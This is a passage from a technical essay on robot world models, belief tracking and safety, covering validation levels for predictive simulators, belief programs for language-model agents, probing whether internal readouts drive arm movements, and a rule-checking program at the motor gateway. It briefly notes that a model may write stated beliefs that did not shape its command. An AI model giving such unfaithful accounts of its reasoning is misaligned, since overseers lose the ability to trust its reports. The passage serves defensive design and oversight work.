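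In the kitchen, a planned grasp that has not yet been reported on has only its prior probability of 0.70. That is enough for the one-centimetre test lift, which needed 0.091, but not for carrying the pot. The record should also keep the last sighting, marked as stale, because after a failed grasp the object may well still be where it was last seen. REALM already stores every earlier state, so this would mainly require a new label and a rule about which actions may rely on it.

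### Why a simulated outcome is not an observation

REALM's reconciliation stage accepts real and generated images in the same format, but requires synthetic pixels to be marked in the generated ones. Without that mark, a detector could find a pot in a generated image and report it the same way as a pot in a real one.

Let *o* be the image before a grasp, *a* the command, and *ô* a predictive model's picture of the result. The model computes *ô* from *o* and *a*, perhaps with some random numbers, so nothing that happens to the pot afterwards can affect it. If *H* means that the gripper is holding the pot, then

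$$P(H \mid o, a, \hat{o}) = P(H \mid o, a)$$

The model may help the robot estimate this probability before it acts, but its picture cannot then count again as evidence that the grasp worked. The software can correctly record that the model predicted *H* at a certain time, but this is an attestation of a prediction whose root is the old image.

Engineers also use predictive models to test robots, by letting a control program act in the imagined world and counting its successes. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels that a model should pass before anyone treats such a count as safety evidence:

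| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stable. |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results. |
| L2 | Within declared conditions and a declared length of run, reactions match real behaviour, and the software refuses anything outside them. |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the control program. |
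| L4 | Within the declared conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality. |

A realistic video is only the lowest level because these models learn from recordings of what people chose to do. If the cooks in the recordings always took the cloth off the handle first, the model has no basis for predicting the result of a grasp through the cloth, but it may still generate a convincing video of the pot rising. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

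The lower levels were measured on two driving models, Vista and Epona. The one with the better image quality was worse at following the commanded actions. This shows that the rankings can differ, but two models are too few to show how often they do. The five levels have not yet been shown to be sufficient or in the right order, and there are no general methods yet for detecting inputs outside a model's declared conditions.

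Even at L4, a model's results describe grasps in general. They could support the estimate that 70% of grasps on this handle hold, but they could not show that the grasp at 10:00:05 held.

### A separate belief model

Simulating the future is also a poor way to find out what the robot is unsure of now. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that is about to change lanes and can't see into its blind spot. A simulator may generate futures in which the lane is empty, and the car then moves over into another vehicle. In the kitchen, if there is a 1% chance that a child is behind the counter, there is about an 82% chance that 20 independent simulations would all leave the child out.

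Kumar and colleagues therefore let a language-model agent query a separate program that keeps a probability for each possible state. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the program first treats every possible location of an object as equally likely. If a lid could be in any of eight cupboards, each has a probability of 1/8. Once the agent has checked three cupboards and not found the lid, each of the other five has a probability of 1/5. The agent can query the program for the lid's location and get a ranked list of possible locations, which helps it decide whether to search or act.

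They tested this in three text-based games with three language models, and report that access to the beliefs improved performance. They wrote the belief programs by hand for each game, so the result does not show that a robot could learn an accurate program. The games also report the contents of an opened cupboard correctly, whereas a robot's camera can miss things. If the camera overlooks 10% of lids, failing to see the lid in the first cupboard should lower the probability that it is there from 12.5% to about 1.4%. If the robot lowered the probability to zero, it would never look there again.

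An accurate belief program helps only if the agent uses it. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which agents with access to a perfect simulator often failed to consult it or misused its output. Some did worse when they had to use it.

### Does the stated belief drive the arm?

Engineers can read a correct proposition from a robot's network even when the robot's movements don't depend on it. Suppose they train a small program to read "the gripper is holding the pot" from the numbers inside a vision-language-action model, and the program is right 99% of the time. The information is present in the network, but the motor commands may depend on something else, such as the fingers having stopped moving, which in the demonstrations nearly always meant that the hand had the pot.

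Ordinary tests would not reveal the difference, because the two signals agree in them. If a cloth covered the handle, the program might correctly output "not holding" while the arm moved toward the sink. Correcting the proposition would then have no effect on the arm.

PACTS reports nearly perfect agreement in simulation between the predicted conditions and what happened when the robot carried out the generated movements. This makes the predictions useful to a planner but does not show that they influence the movements. To find out, an experimenter could keep the image the same, hold one condition at "false" while the network refines its output, and see whether the movement changes. If "the door is open" influences the movement, holding it at "false" should send the robot to the button that opens the door.

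Written explanations need the same caution, because a language model that must state its beliefs before moving, as with Auriga's gateway, may write a sensible list that did not affect its choice of command.

Until such a test succeeds, the system should treat a proposition read from the network as another report. Its source is the readout program, its root is the camera image, and it can be wrong like any other detection. It becomes an accepted proposition only when some component uses it as a premise.

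### What a check at the motors can secure

That component can be a conventional program at the single gateway to the motors. It does not need to know why the network chose a movement. It calculates where the next second of commands would take the hand and compares the path with rules such as these:

- The hand stays within two centimetres of the hob until the wrist sensor and a separate camera program both support "the gripper is holding the pot".
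- The hand stays out of a zone around any detected person.
- The wrist does not tip the pot without current permission from the cook.

These limits hold whatever happens inside the network, provided that the sensors are right, the calculated path is accurate, and no command can bypass the program. This also eases the problem of scale, because people have to define only the propositions that the rules mention. The network can still use all the detail in the image to control the movement.

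Such a program cannot make the robot competent or prevent harm that no rule describes. Some rules also depend on facts that the commands do not contain, such as whether the pot holds dishwater or the cook's stock.

After a refusal, the arm stops and the next image looks almost the same, so the network may generate the same forbidden movement again while the robot holds a pot of hot water. The designers could add the refusal to the network's instruction, but the training data may not have included such instructions. They therefore also need a conventional program that takes over after a few refusals and carries out the fallback that the household has permitted.
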